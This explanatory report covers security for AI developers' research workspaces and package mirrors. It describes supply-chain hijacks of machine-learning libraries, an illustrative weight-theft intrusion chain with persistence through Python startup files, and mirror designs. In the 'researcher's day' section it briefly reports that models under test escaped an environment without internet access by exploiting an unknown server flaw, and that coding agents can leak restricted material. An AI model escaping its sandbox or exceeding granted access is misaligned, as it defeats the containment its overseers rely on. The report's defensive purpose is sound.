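# Managed research workspaces and curated package mirrors at AI developers

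## What a research workspace has to protect and how an intrusion reaches it

A managed research workspace is a computing environment that an organisation sets up and runs for its researchers, so that they do not each build their own on a laptop. An internal package mirror is the organisation's own server between those researchers and the public sources of software libraries, and it determines which libraries they can install. AI developers have a particular reason to want both, because their researchers install new software and run unfamiliar code every day, often on machines with a path to the weights of unreleased models.

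Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until a model works, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them more than a developer's other assets. Producing them takes hardware, data and algorithmic skill. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes far less. The thief needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights, and computing power, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

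OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which describes the company's research clusters, also puts unreleased weights first. It mentions "algorithmic secrets" as well, the techniques that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that such techniques halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which RAND counts as an advantage for defenders because unauthorised copying becomes easier to notice or prevent. A training technique fits in a short message, and it sits in source code on developers' own drives. A limit on the volume of outgoing data can therefore protect weights, but it will not stop someone from sending out a technique.

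### A researcher's day

Suppose a researcher reads a paper in the morning and wants to try its method. The researcher installs the paper's library and pastes an example into a notebook (a document that runs code piece by piece and shows the results next to it), then downloads a public dataset and an openly released model for comparison. In the afternoon, the researcher connects to a cluster of GPUs, the processors that train and run large models, and starts an overnight job. Meanwhile, an AI coding agent, a model that writes and executes commands, has been repairing a broken test and has installed three more libraries.

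Nobody in this story has been careless, but each step affects security. Installing a library can mean running a stranger's code with the researcher's permissions, and code pasted into the notebook runs with the same permissions. The dataset and the model are large files from outsiders, and some model file formats can contain executable code as well as numbers. Connecting to the cluster requires a credential (a password, key or token), which a program running under the researcher's account can often read. The same account therefore runs some of the least trusted code in the company and has access to its most valuable files.

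Coding agents do all of this faster and without supervision. An agent may accept an oddly spelled package name that might make a person hesitate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code can pass restricted material to users who aren't cleared to see it. Agents can also cause a breach without an outside attacker. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models being tested in an environment without direct internet access had got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a server product that fetches and stores packages for a company.

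### Packages, dependencies and registries

A package is an archive file of code with a name and a version number. A dependency is a package that another package needs to work. The installer automatically fetches dependencies and their own dependencies, so a researcher who types one name may receive dozens of packages from people the researcher has never heard of. A package registry is a public server from which installers download packages. PyPI is the registry for Python, the main language of machine learning, and npm is the one for JavaScript. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*, all Python developers can publish packages on PyPI as well as download them.

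By default, pip, Python's standard installer, does not check for remote tampering and runs arbitrary code from the packages it handles, according to *Secure installs* in its manual. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* lists four occasions when a package's code can run.

1. During installation, if the package arrives as a source distribution. The installer then has to build it, and building means running a program that the package's author supplied. By a count that Christopher Ariza presented at the PyTexas conference in 2026, 454 of the top 1,000 packages on PyPI still include the older kind of build script.
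2. On import, when a program loads the package in order to use it.
3. At every start of Python, through a small file whose name ends in .pth. Python reads all such files in the folder of installed packages and executes any line that begins with the word "import".
4. Also at every start, through a module named sitecustomize or usercustomize, which Python looks for and loads if it exists.

A pip user can avoid the build step by accepting only wheels, which are prebuilt packages that the installer only unpacks. A second option makes pip reject any file whose hash, a digital fingerprint, doesn't match one the user has recorded. Neither option helps on the other three occasions if the file was already malicious when its hash was recorded, because a wheel can contain a .pth file as easily as a source distribution can.

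The startup files are the least intuitive part, because their executable lines run whether or not the program uses the package, according to the Python documentation's *site* page. Someone who installed a malicious package last week will run the attacker's code by opening Python today, even just to add two numbers. A hijacked release of the litellm library worked this way in March 2026. Python 3.15 has begun to retire the "import" lines in .pth files, and version 3.18 will ignore them. The Handbook describes this as closing the opening, which seems too generous, because Python 3.15 also introduced .start files. These name functions for Python to call at every startup, and a hostile package can include one instead. With a .start file, though, a reviewer can see which function will run and where to find it.

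The defaults have changed more for JavaScript. Until this year, npm automatically ran installation scripts from every dependency. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, announced in June that version 12 would run them only for packages a project has explicitly approved, and would also stop fetching dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses without permission. Version 12 became the standard release in July, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). No installer can switch off code that runs when a program loads a library, since running that code is the reason for having the library.

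### The intrusion chain

To steal the weights, an attacker who starts from a public registry has to reach the storage that holds them and then get the files out. The steps this takes form the intrusion chain. The example below is made up but involves nothing unusual.

1. Delivery. The attacker takes over the PyPI account of a volunteer who maintains a popular plotting library and publishes a new version with some hostile lines added. A researcher installs it.
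2. Code execution. The researcher imports the library in a notebook, and the hostile lines run.
3. Credential theft. The code searches the researcher's home folder and sends the attacker the key that opens the GPU cluster.
4. Persistence, which means keeping access after a restart, a logout or a new session. The code writes a .pth file of its own, so that it runs again whenever Python starts, even if the researcher has since removed the plotting library.
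5. Movement to other systems. The attacker logs in to the cluster with the stolen key and from there reaches the storage server that holds the model.
6. Collection. The attacker finds the weight files, gathers them in one folder and splits them into pieces of a few gigabytes.
7. Removal of data. The pieces leave over ordinary encrypted web connections to a rented storage account, and the attacker now has a complete copy of the model's weights.

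The fourth step has its own entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE ATT&CK's *Event Triggered Execution* (2025) names two families of malware that have used Python's startup files, and rates the technique as hard to prevent because it abuses a normal system feature. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) reports that the catalogue's October 2026 edition divides attacks on organisations' computer systems into 15 tactics and 227 techniques, which is much more detailed than the seven steps.

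Real intrusions are also less orderly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that attackers typically combine several methods, in sequence or in parallel, and some steps can be skipped. For instance, if the stolen key works from any computer, the attacker may not need persistence on the researcher's machine. The order is still useful because one can ask which step a control interrupts and what the attacker already has by then.

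The chain covers only intrusions through software. RAND's list of ways to steal weights also includes bribery, extortion, wiretaps and armed break-ins, and RAND warns that extra investment against one category does not make up for a gap in another. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for the later study on algorithmic insights were most worried about human sources. They also rated attacks through the software supply chain as feasible for every class of attacker, down to a single amateur with a few days and $1,000. These ratings are expert judgement and concern insights, which are easier to steal than weights. An amateur who can get a bad package onto one researcher's machine may still be unable to complete the remaining steps.

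### Locking the laptop or building the controls in

Research laptops are hard to lock down because researchers' software needs change often. Removing administrator rights, allowing only a short list of approved programs and requiring a request to the security team for anything new suits an accounts department, where the software rarely changes. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that research work is varied and changes quickly, that researchers need enough access to be productive, and that some exceptions are vital. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed most about the measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture at its two highest security levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A researcher who must wait three days for a library also has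 every reason to download it on a private machine, which the security team cannot monitor.

The alternative is to build the controls into shared infrastructure and make the safe path the easy one. The researcher types the same installation command as before, without filling in a form, and the company's settings direct it to the internal mirror. The security team maintains one server instead of policing every laptop. Parts of this approach are already in use. OpenAI's research environment, as the company described it in 2024, blocks outgoing connections except to destinations on an allowlist. Access to storage that holds weights requires approval from more than one person and expires after a set time. RAND asks for weights to be kept on servers and off local devices from the second of its five security levels upward, and it expects narrower software interfaces to the weights to ease much of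 the conflict over who may have access.

Moving controls off the laptop does not eliminate the expense and delay they cause. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its work to strengthen the security of its research environments, which was on shared infrastructure, had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Five controls make up the design.

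- An internal package mirror supplies researchers with packages from the public registries and refuses those that the organisation does not permit.
- An ephemeral workspace is a cloud development environment that starts from a clean image for each session and ceases to exist afterwards.
- A virtual desktop runs on a remote server, here one close to the weights, and sends the user only images of the screen.
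- Outbound filtering blocks or limits the connections that machines inside the network can open to the outside.
- Device trust grants access according to the identity and security state of the user's machine as well as the user's login.

### A notional laboratory

Comparing these controls takes numbers, and AI developers publish few about their own networks. All later calculations therefore use one invented laboratory. It employs 200 researchers and has a single model to protect, with 500 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each parameter takes two bytes of storage, a common format for large models, which gives

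500,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte.

The laboratory does not represent any real company. Its one-terabyte model is at the small end of the sizes RAND described in 2024, when frontier models already reached terabytes, and would fit on a consumer drive. An attacker who could process the files before sending them might shrink them, for example by rounding each parameter to one byte, which would halve the total size but reduce the model's quality somewhat. The later calculations use the full terabyte.

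## How trusted machine-learning packages have been hijacked

Delivery, the first step of the intrusion chain, usually depends on a user's mistake. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, often ones with misspelled names that a hurried person might install. In a hijack, the attacker publishes a hostile version of a library that researchers already trust, and the next routine installation fetches it without any mistake by the user.

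The cases below are sorted by how the attacker gained the ability to publish, because each route gets past a different check. Checking a package's name carefully does not reveal a malicious release published with a stolen token, and an attacker can still take over the system that builds a company's releases even if the company protects its tokens.

### A private package's name on a public registry

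PyTorch is one of the main libraries for training neural networks. In December 2022 its nightly builds, test versions compiled every day, needed a package named torchtriton, which the project hosted on its own server. An attacker uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. The PyTorch team, quoted by the security company Sophos, explained that PyPI took precedence over the project's server, so pip installed the attacker's package instead. This technique, known as dependency confusion, did not require breaking into anything that belonged to PyTorch.

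PyTorch (2022) told everyone who had installed a Linux nightly build through pip between 25 and 30 December to remove it immediately. SecurityWeek reported that the hostile program took up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and all the files in the folder that holds SSH keys (the keys for logging in to other machines), provided each file was under about 100 kilobytes. According to the security company Wiz (2022), the program sent the files out inside DNS queries, the lookups computers make to find an internet address. The uploader later denied malicious intent and said the data was gone.

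The harm was limited because users of PyTorch's stable releases never received the package, and the program ran only when someone imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. But any organisation that names its own internal packages has the same weakness if its installers also check a public registry.

### A poisoned build workflow

Ultralytics publishes a popular library for detecting objects in images. Like many open-source projects, it used GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs a project's tests and builds its releases. One of its workflows started whenever an outsider proposed a change to the code, and it ran with the project's privileges. In December 2024 an attacker proposed a change from a branch whose name contained commands. The workflow inserted that name into a command line, which executed the commands.

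From there the attacker planted files in the build cache, which GitHub Actions keeps between runs to save time. The release workflow later built those files into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. The public source code stayed clean, so someone who reviewed it before installing would have found nothing wrong. The added code mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Users noticed that the package on PyPI differed from the source on GitHub, and the project removed both versions. Two days later the attacker published two more, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, with a PyPI token that the project had not revoked.

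A cryptocurrency miner does relatively little harm, since it wastes computing power and tends to be noticed. The 2026 attackers used the same kind of access to steal credentials. The outsider got in through a trigger named pull_request_target, which was also involved in two of the attacks below. PyPI now advises projects to avoid the trigger.

### A publishing token stolen through a security scanner

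LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call models from many AI companies through one interface. PyPI records 15 to 20 million installations of it a week. The machines that run it tend to hold valuable keys, because each AI company bills usage to a key.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known security flaws, which LiteLLM ran as part of its automated builds. According to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, a group that calls itself TeamPCP stole an access token from Trivy through a badly configured pull_request_target workflow and used it about three weeks later, on 19 March 2026, to compromise the scanner. The compromised scanner then ran inside LiteLLM's builds, where it could read LiteLLM's publishing token. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release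 process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives 10:39 UTC as the time of the first, 1.82.7. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a startup file.

Both versions searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, secrets in environment variables (settings that programs pass to one another) and tokens for Kubernetes, the system many companies use to run software across a cluster. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

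The discovery was partly luck, because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer ran out of resources and crashed. Researchers at FutureSearch traced the crash to the package at 11:48 UTC, according to the security company Integrity360. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with automated messages and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned".

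Accounts differ widely on how long the two versions stayed available. LiteLLM's maintainers say about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. An analysis by the security company Snyk, reprinted in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, gives a figure of roughly three hours. PyPI's own records show that it quarantined the versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. The first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload, and PyPI acted on it 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

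PyPI's figure is the one to use, and its download count supports it. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700 downloads a minute.

119,000 downloads ÷ 40 minutes ≈ 2,980 a minute

119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute

For the 40-minute account to be right, the two bad versions would have to have been downloaded at a far higher rate than all versions of LiteLLM normally are. The longer window fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's advice was also more cautious than its 40-minute figure. It told users to check anything installed up to 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the files.

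A malicious LiteLLM release available for 152 minutes would probably infect at least one environment at the notional laboratory, which is all the attacker needs. Suppose all 200 researchers use a tool that fetches the newest LiteLLM once a day, at times spread evenly over 24 hours because coding agents and scheduled jobs also run at night. The expected number of infected environments is then 200 × 152 ÷ 1,440, or about 21. If only one researcher in ten used the tool, the expected number would still be about two.

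### From LiteLLM to Mercor

Many of the people who installed the malicious versions had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on it, and 88 per cent of these had version rules that allowed the malicious releases. A developer who installed an agent framework that morning could receive LiteLLM as a dependency of a dependency. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made bundle of a program and everything it needs) were not affected, because the image used pinned, or fixed, versions.

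Mercor is the best-known victim. It recruits specialists, such as doctors and lawyers, to write and grade training material for AI developers. At the end of March 2026, Mercor confirmed a security incident linked to the LiteLLM compromise and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data, and Meta paused its work with the company.

Mercor did not explain in its statement how the intruders got from a Python package to company data. The malware's list of targets suggests that they took a cloud key or database password from one infected machine and used it to log in to the company's storage. If so, removing the package afterwards would not have locked them out.

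The damage also spread from one supplier to another. A weakness in Trivy's workflow exposed LiteLLM, which in turn exposed Mercor, which held material belonging to AI developers. A developer that had never installed LiteLLM could still have had training material at risk through Mercor. An internal package mirror protects only the organisation that installs through it, so a developer that shares sensitive work with contractors has to ask what they install and from where.

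### Release pipelines taken over

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system for replacing long-lived tokens with ones that expire shortly after each release. An attacker who steals one of these tokens has to use it almost immediately. In two later attacks, the attackers got around this by taking control of the release process.

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) lists the three weaknesses the attacker combined.

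1. A pull_request_target workflow ran code from an outsider's proposed change.
2. That code planted files in a build cache that the real release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, the planted code read a short-lived token from the machine's memory. The token identified the build to npm as TanStack's own, and the attacker published with it.

The hostile code broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its regular publishing step. But the malware already had the token and published the packages anyway. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* says that an outside researcher reported the attack within 20 to 26 minutes and that the maintainers marked the versions as deprecated within the hour. Deprecation warns users but doesn't block downloads. npm's rules prevented the maintainers from deleting versions that other packages depended on, so the files stayed downloadable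 for hours, according to the developer news site devtake.

The malware, which started in web libraries, also spread by itself. It searched for npm packages that its victim could publish and released infected versions of those too (VPNCentral, *TanStack npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack Targeting CI Credentials*). By the next day, trackers had counted at least 169 affected packages. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) lists two Python packages among them that AI developers are likely to use: mistralai, which connects programs to the French company Mistral's models, and guardrails-ai.

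LiteLLM's second hijack, in October, took longer to prepare and began with a key that nobody had revoked. Jensen and Wang (2026), who both work at LiteLLM, describe the sequence of events in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

- On 27 May an employee accidentally published the master key of an internal system for running coding agents. The company noticed, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it.
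- On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an intruder used the key to enter that system. It held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation, with no limits on what the token could do. The intruder used this token to steal similar ones from two engineers.
- On 21 October the intruder tried to point the release process at a look-alike copy of the source code. The change could not get the approval it needed, so the intruder switched off the restriction with the owner's token.
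- A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to speed up bug fixes, and any two engineers could now release. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other.

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the release, so it would have passed a check that it came from that pipeline. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) compared the release with the public source code and found that the hostile files had never been in that code.

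The device in the office was a good control, but Jensen and Wang point out that an intruder with the owner's token could have removed the rule even if nobody had relaxed it. The agent system seems to me the more important lesson for AI developers. It was experimental and needed permission only to propose code changes, yet someone had given it the most powerful credential in the company.

### Publisher accounts

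On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's library for building AI agents. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reports that they came from Microsoft's official PyPI account. The attacker probably took over that account, but nobody has confirmed it. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reported that Microsoft had still not explained the hijack five days later. Read's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026) lists signs that the upload bypassed the project's usual process. The project's GitHub page shows no release 1.26.1, and the upload contained only a wheel, while genuine releases also include a source distribution.

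The malware mainly targeted Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It copied stored credentials and also requested new ones from Azure and GitHub, which issue them to programs running on machines they trust. Companies often recommend short-lived credentials because a stolen one soon expires, but this malware could request a fresh one and send it to the attacker within seconds.

There were probably few victims, because the attacker collected the stolen data through a free public web service that, according to Read, captured at most 50 messages. Even so, each message could contain working credentials for a company's cloud.

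A similar attack hit PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising model-training code, on 30 April 2026. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, to a compromise of the publisher's account. These versions stole developers' credentials and, like the TanStack malware, used them to publish more infected packages. NewMaxx links this attack to TeamPCP as well. The attacks between March and May are therefore closer to a single campaign, in which each theft supplied credentials for the next, than to unrelated incidents.

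### Exposure windows

The exposure window is the time between the publication of a malicious version and its removal or blocking.

| Route | Malicious versions | Exposure window | How it came to light | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private name copied on PyPI | torchtriton, December 2022 | Up to 5 days | PyTorch became aware on 30 December | SSH keys and small files from the home folder |
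| Poisoned build workflow | Ultralytics 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, December 2024 | About 12 hours for the first version | Users saw that the package differed from its source | Computing power |
| Token stolen through a scanner | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | A bug in the malware crashed a machine | Cloud, SSH, Kubernetes and database credentials |
| Publisher account | PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, April 2026 | Less than a day | Security companies reported it the same day | Developers' credentials |
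| Release pipeline | 84 versions of 42 TanStack packages, May 2026 | Several hours | An outside researcher, after 20 to 26 min | Cloud, npm, GitHub and SSH credentials |
| Release pipeline | LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | 1 h 43 min on PyPI, 2 h 34 min for container images | An outside researcher, after 26 min | Cloud and SSH credentials, browser passwords, keys for AI services |
| Publisher account (suspected) | agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, November 2026 | At most 55 min and 22 min | Outside security researchers | Azure, GitHub and registry credentials |

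The October times come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The container images stayed up longer than the PyPI release because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Read's timeline shows only that both agent-framework versions were gone by about 21:30 UTC. OpenSourceMalware believes PyPI had already quarantined 1.26.1 when the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which would mean 1.26.1 was available for at most 33 minutes.

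All the 2026 windows are shorter than a day, so waiting before installing a new version looks attractive. How long to wait is a separate decision with its own drawbacks. The table can include only attacks that somebody noticed, and that bias matters when deciding how long to wait. Outsiders raised the alarm in all five of the 2026 cases, and in March a bug in the malware helped them. TanStack's maintainers admitted that they had no internal alerts. An attacker who changed a few lines and stole nothing for a month might have a far longer window.

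Quick reports don't guarantee quick removal either. In late March, TeamPCP also hijacked Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services. Reports from trusted researchers triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine, but the quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, compared with the 1 hour and 12 minutes PyPI's staff had needed for LiteLLM.

A company can remain exposed after PyPI removes a compromised version of a package. A mirror that saved a copy will keep supplying it, and a container image built with that version will contain it until someone rebuilds the image.

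### Why disabling install scripts is not enough

Guides written after such attacks often advise users to stop packages from running scripts during installation. For example, hari7261's *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)* recommends this for all three common JavaScript installers. The setting is useful because it blocks malware that needs an install script to start. For Python packages, the nearest equivalent is to accept only wheels.

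A researcher who accepted only wheels could still receive the .pth file in LiteLLM 1.82.8, and its malicious line would run the next time Python started. That could be seconds after installation, because test runners, notebooks and pip itself are all Python programs, which may be why PyPI describes the March malware as running "on install". LiteLLM 1.107.0 and both bad versions of agent-framework also used startup files. According to Singh, the October malware also left a background process that contacted the attacker every hour for new code to run, so deleting LiteLLM later could not undo whatever that code had done.

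Python has an option that skips this startup stage, but Python then no longer finds installed packages in the usual way, which makes the option useless for everyday research. A mirror could instead inspect each wheel and hold back any that contains a startup file. Some legitimate packages include one, among them setuptools, a standard tool for building Python packages, so the mirror would need a list of exceptions. It would also have to match the file type rather than known names, because the agent-framework attacker changed the names between one version and the next, 33 minutes apart.

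The attackers who compromised PyTorch Lightning put their code in the file that Python runs when a program imports the library, according to *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026). A search for startup files, however thorough, would have missed that code.

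## Building and securing an internal package mirror

With an internal package mirror, the security team can check packages once for everybody instead of on 200 researchers' laptops. For example, it can hold back every wheel that contains a startup file. The team first has to decide where the mirror gets its packages and when.

### Proxy, full copy or allowlist

A caching proxy starts empty and downloads each package from the public registry when a researcher first asks for it, keeping a copy for later requests. A server that holds a full copy downloads the entire registry in advance and then collects changes on a schedule. An allowlist restricts researchers to packages that the organisation has approved, and it needs a proxy or a copying server to apply it. The terms vary. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package index mirrors and caches* uses "mirror" only for whole or partial copies,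 but caches and proxies can also do the job of an internal package mirror.

An AI developer can afford the disks to copy all of PyPI but would never use most of the contents. piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 736,344 packages in March. velodex's *From bandersnatch*, part of the manual for a caching server, puts the registry's size at 41.8 terabytes, about 42 times the size of the notional laboratory's model. In an older snapshot of PyPI's statistics, when the registry held 21.0 terabytes, TensorFlow, a library for training neural networks, and its variants took up at least 2.2 terabytes. Nearly two thirds of that was nightly builds.

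Machine-learning projects have made full copies of package indexes impractical for some organisations. OpenDev, which runs the servers that build and test the OpenStack cloud software, replaced its full copy with a caching proxy. One of its operators wrote in a discussion of *PEP 833*, a proposal about Python's package indexes, that the copy had grown at least tenfold within a few months when AI projects began uploading huge nightly builds.

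Filters can shrink a full copy made with bandersnatch, the usual tool. Its *Mirror filtering* documentation describes rules that skip projects above a certain size or keep only the latest few versions. Dropping old versions can break packages that need them. A project that outgrows the size limit stops receiving updates, so researchers can go on installing the last copied version without any sign that they are missing security fixes.

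A proxy stores only what someone has requested. According to velodex, most organisations use a set of packages thousands of times smaller than PyPI. That looks optimistic for machine learning, because a thousandth of PyPI's 41.8 terabytes is about 42 gigabytes, and all the versions of PyTorch together took up 155.5 gigabytes in the older PyPI snapshot. Even several times that amount would fit on one ordinary disk. But the proxy has to contact PyPI while the researcher waits, so the protected network needs a live connection to the outside.

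| Design | What the server stores | When a new package becomes available | What researchers can install if PyPI is down | Malicious packages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caching proxy for everything | Packages someone has requested | At once | Packages already stored | None |
| Full copy | The whole registry | After the next synchronisation | Everything copied so far | None |
| Allowlist on a proxy or copy | Approved packages only | After approval, plus any synchronisation | Approved packages already stored | Those with names nobody approved |

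Without extra rules, a proxy or full copy of PyPI supplies whatever PyPI supplies, including malware. Either is still useful for security because it gives the organisation one place to add rules and one record of who installed what.

### Pointing installers at the mirror

An installer looks for packages at an address called an index. pip's default index is PyPI, and one line in a configuration file changes it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, publishes a tool for running an allowlist. The tool's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Nexus Allowlist*, show the line for a single user and for everyone on a machine. The security team can put that line in the standard machine image.

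Each tool needs its own setting, and some need more than one. For example, pipx, which installs command-line programs written in Python, also downloads shared libraries for its own use. According to pipx's *Use a private index*, these come from the private index only if the user sets certain environment variables before the first installation.

The mirror has to replace PyPI in pip's settings, because using both is dangerous. The mistake is easy to make, since pip's index-url option sets the main index and the similarly named extra-index-url adds another. Suppose the notional laboratory has an internal package called lab-evals, now at version 1.4, and a researcher publishes a notebook that names it. An attacker then uploads a package with the same name to PyPI as version 99.0. The next researcher to install lab-evals on a machine that uses both indexes gets the attacker's package. According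 to its manual, pip checks every location, gives none of them priority and takes the highest compatible version. By that rule the version number decides which package is installed, although the PyTorch team said in 2022 that PyPI had taken precedence over its own server.

Hiding the public package on the mirror does not help. One participant in the Python developers' discussion *Dependency notation including the index URL* noted that pip will still find the package if another index offers the same name. The only solution they gave was to avoid every index that the organisation doesn't control.

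A newer installer, uv, has a safer default. According to *Package indexes*, a manual page from uv's developer, Astral, uv stops at the first index that has a package with the requested name. It still tries PyPI last unless the settings name another default index. If the mirror refuses a blocked package with error 403 ("forbidden"), uv stops looking, but after error 404 ("not found") it continues to the next index, which may be PyPI. The Turing's tool returns 403. Its developers chose that code so that pip would not ask users for a password when they request a blocked package, but it would also stop uv from trying another index.

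The same mistake can happen on the server. Many organisations store their internal packages on the server that also fetches public ones, and some of these servers forward any name they don't recognise to PyPI. GitLab's *Dependecy Confusion via Lookup Request Forwarding to PyPi.org* reports this behaviour in GitLab's own package registry and proposes turning the forwarding off by default. Astral describes a subtler version, in which uv by default first sends a request without a password, and some servers, including GitLab's, forward such requests to a public index. uv then receives a public answer and never tries to log in. Users can prevent this by setting uv to log in every time. The security team can also reserve a prefix such as "lab-" for internal packages and block the mirror from looking up names with that prefix on PyPI.

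A general fix is unlikely soon. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) proposed that registries publish which same-named packages belong to the same project, so that installers could stop with an error in all other cases. It had provisional acceptance for three years but never met the conditions for final acceptance, which were working versions in PyPI, a second registry and pip. Python's maintainers have now rejected it, so each organisation has to get its own settings right.

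### Routes that bypass the mirror

The index setting is only a default, which a researcher, a coding agent or a malicious program can override by naming a different index in the installation command. The Python mirror can also be bypassed unintentionally in four ways.

- Direct installation from Git. pip accepts the address of a code repository in place of a package name. Research code often never reaches PyPI, so the instructions that come with a new paper may tell readers to install it this way.
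- Conda channels. Conda is another installer, popular in scientific computing, and it gets its packages from its own registries, called channels.
- Container images. An image arrives with its packages already installed, so the mirror never handles them. When attackers hijacked LiteLLM for the second time, in October 2026, the malicious container images stayed available longer than the release on PyPI.
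- Editor extensions. Code editors download extensions from their own marketplaces, and an extension usually runs with the researcher's permissions.

Each way of installing software needs its own internal source. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins et al., 2019) recommends copying the Python, Conda and R registries and the Linux software repositories. It treats Julia and Java packages as important, but less so. It also recommends a Git server inside the protected environment. For code published with a research paper, a reviewer could import a fixed version of the repository to that server for researchers to install.

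Commercial mirror products can handle many package formats on one machine, which saves work but makes that machine more valuable to an attacker. Researchers can still bypass the mirror until the organisation blocks direct connections to the public package sources.

### The Data Safe Haven

The best-documented package mirror for research is part of the Alan Turing Institute's Data Safe Haven, which sets up a separate cloud environment for each project with sensitive data. Arenas and colleagues, who set out the system's principles, sort projects into five tiers.

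| Tier | Information | Expected attackers | Source of packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public | None in particular | Public registries |
| 1 | Intended for publication | None in particular | Public registries |
| 2 | Confidential, with low consequences if it leaks | Mainly careless colleagues | All packages, through an internal server |
| 3 | Personal or commercially sensitive | Competent hackers and most criminals | Allowlist |
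| 4 | Dangerous to individuals if disclosed, or a likely target for states | States and major criminal groups | Allowlist |

Arenas and colleagues consider the step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 the most significant for both productivity and risk. They worry about "workaround breach", in which well-meaning researchers copy data to their own devices because the secure environment is too awkward. Imposing an allowlist on a project that doesn't need one can therefore make its data less safe.

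By these definitions, the weights of an unreleased frontier model belong in Tier 4. The package servers that the Turing describes in detail serve Tiers 2 and 3, so its experience applies to weaker attackers than an AI developer has to expect.

Data Safe Haven's *Safe Haven Management design* offers two ways to supply packages. The more isolated one uses a pair of servers.

1. The external server downloads packages from the public registry. It accepts no incoming connections, not even from its partner.
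2. The external server pushes the packages to the internal server.
3. The internal server supplies researchers. It cannot open any outgoing connections, not even to its partner.

Packages can pass inwards through the pair of servers, but a researcher's machine cannot use the pair to reach the internet. The cloud network enforces the connection limits, so an attacker who takes over the internal server cannot remove them from there. This arrangement delays access to packages, because the first full copy of PyPI for Tier 2 can take two weeks and a newly approved package has to wait for the next synchronisation. Bandwidth is probably not the main reason the first copy is slow, since 41.8 terabytes would take just under four days over a steady connection of one gigabit per second.

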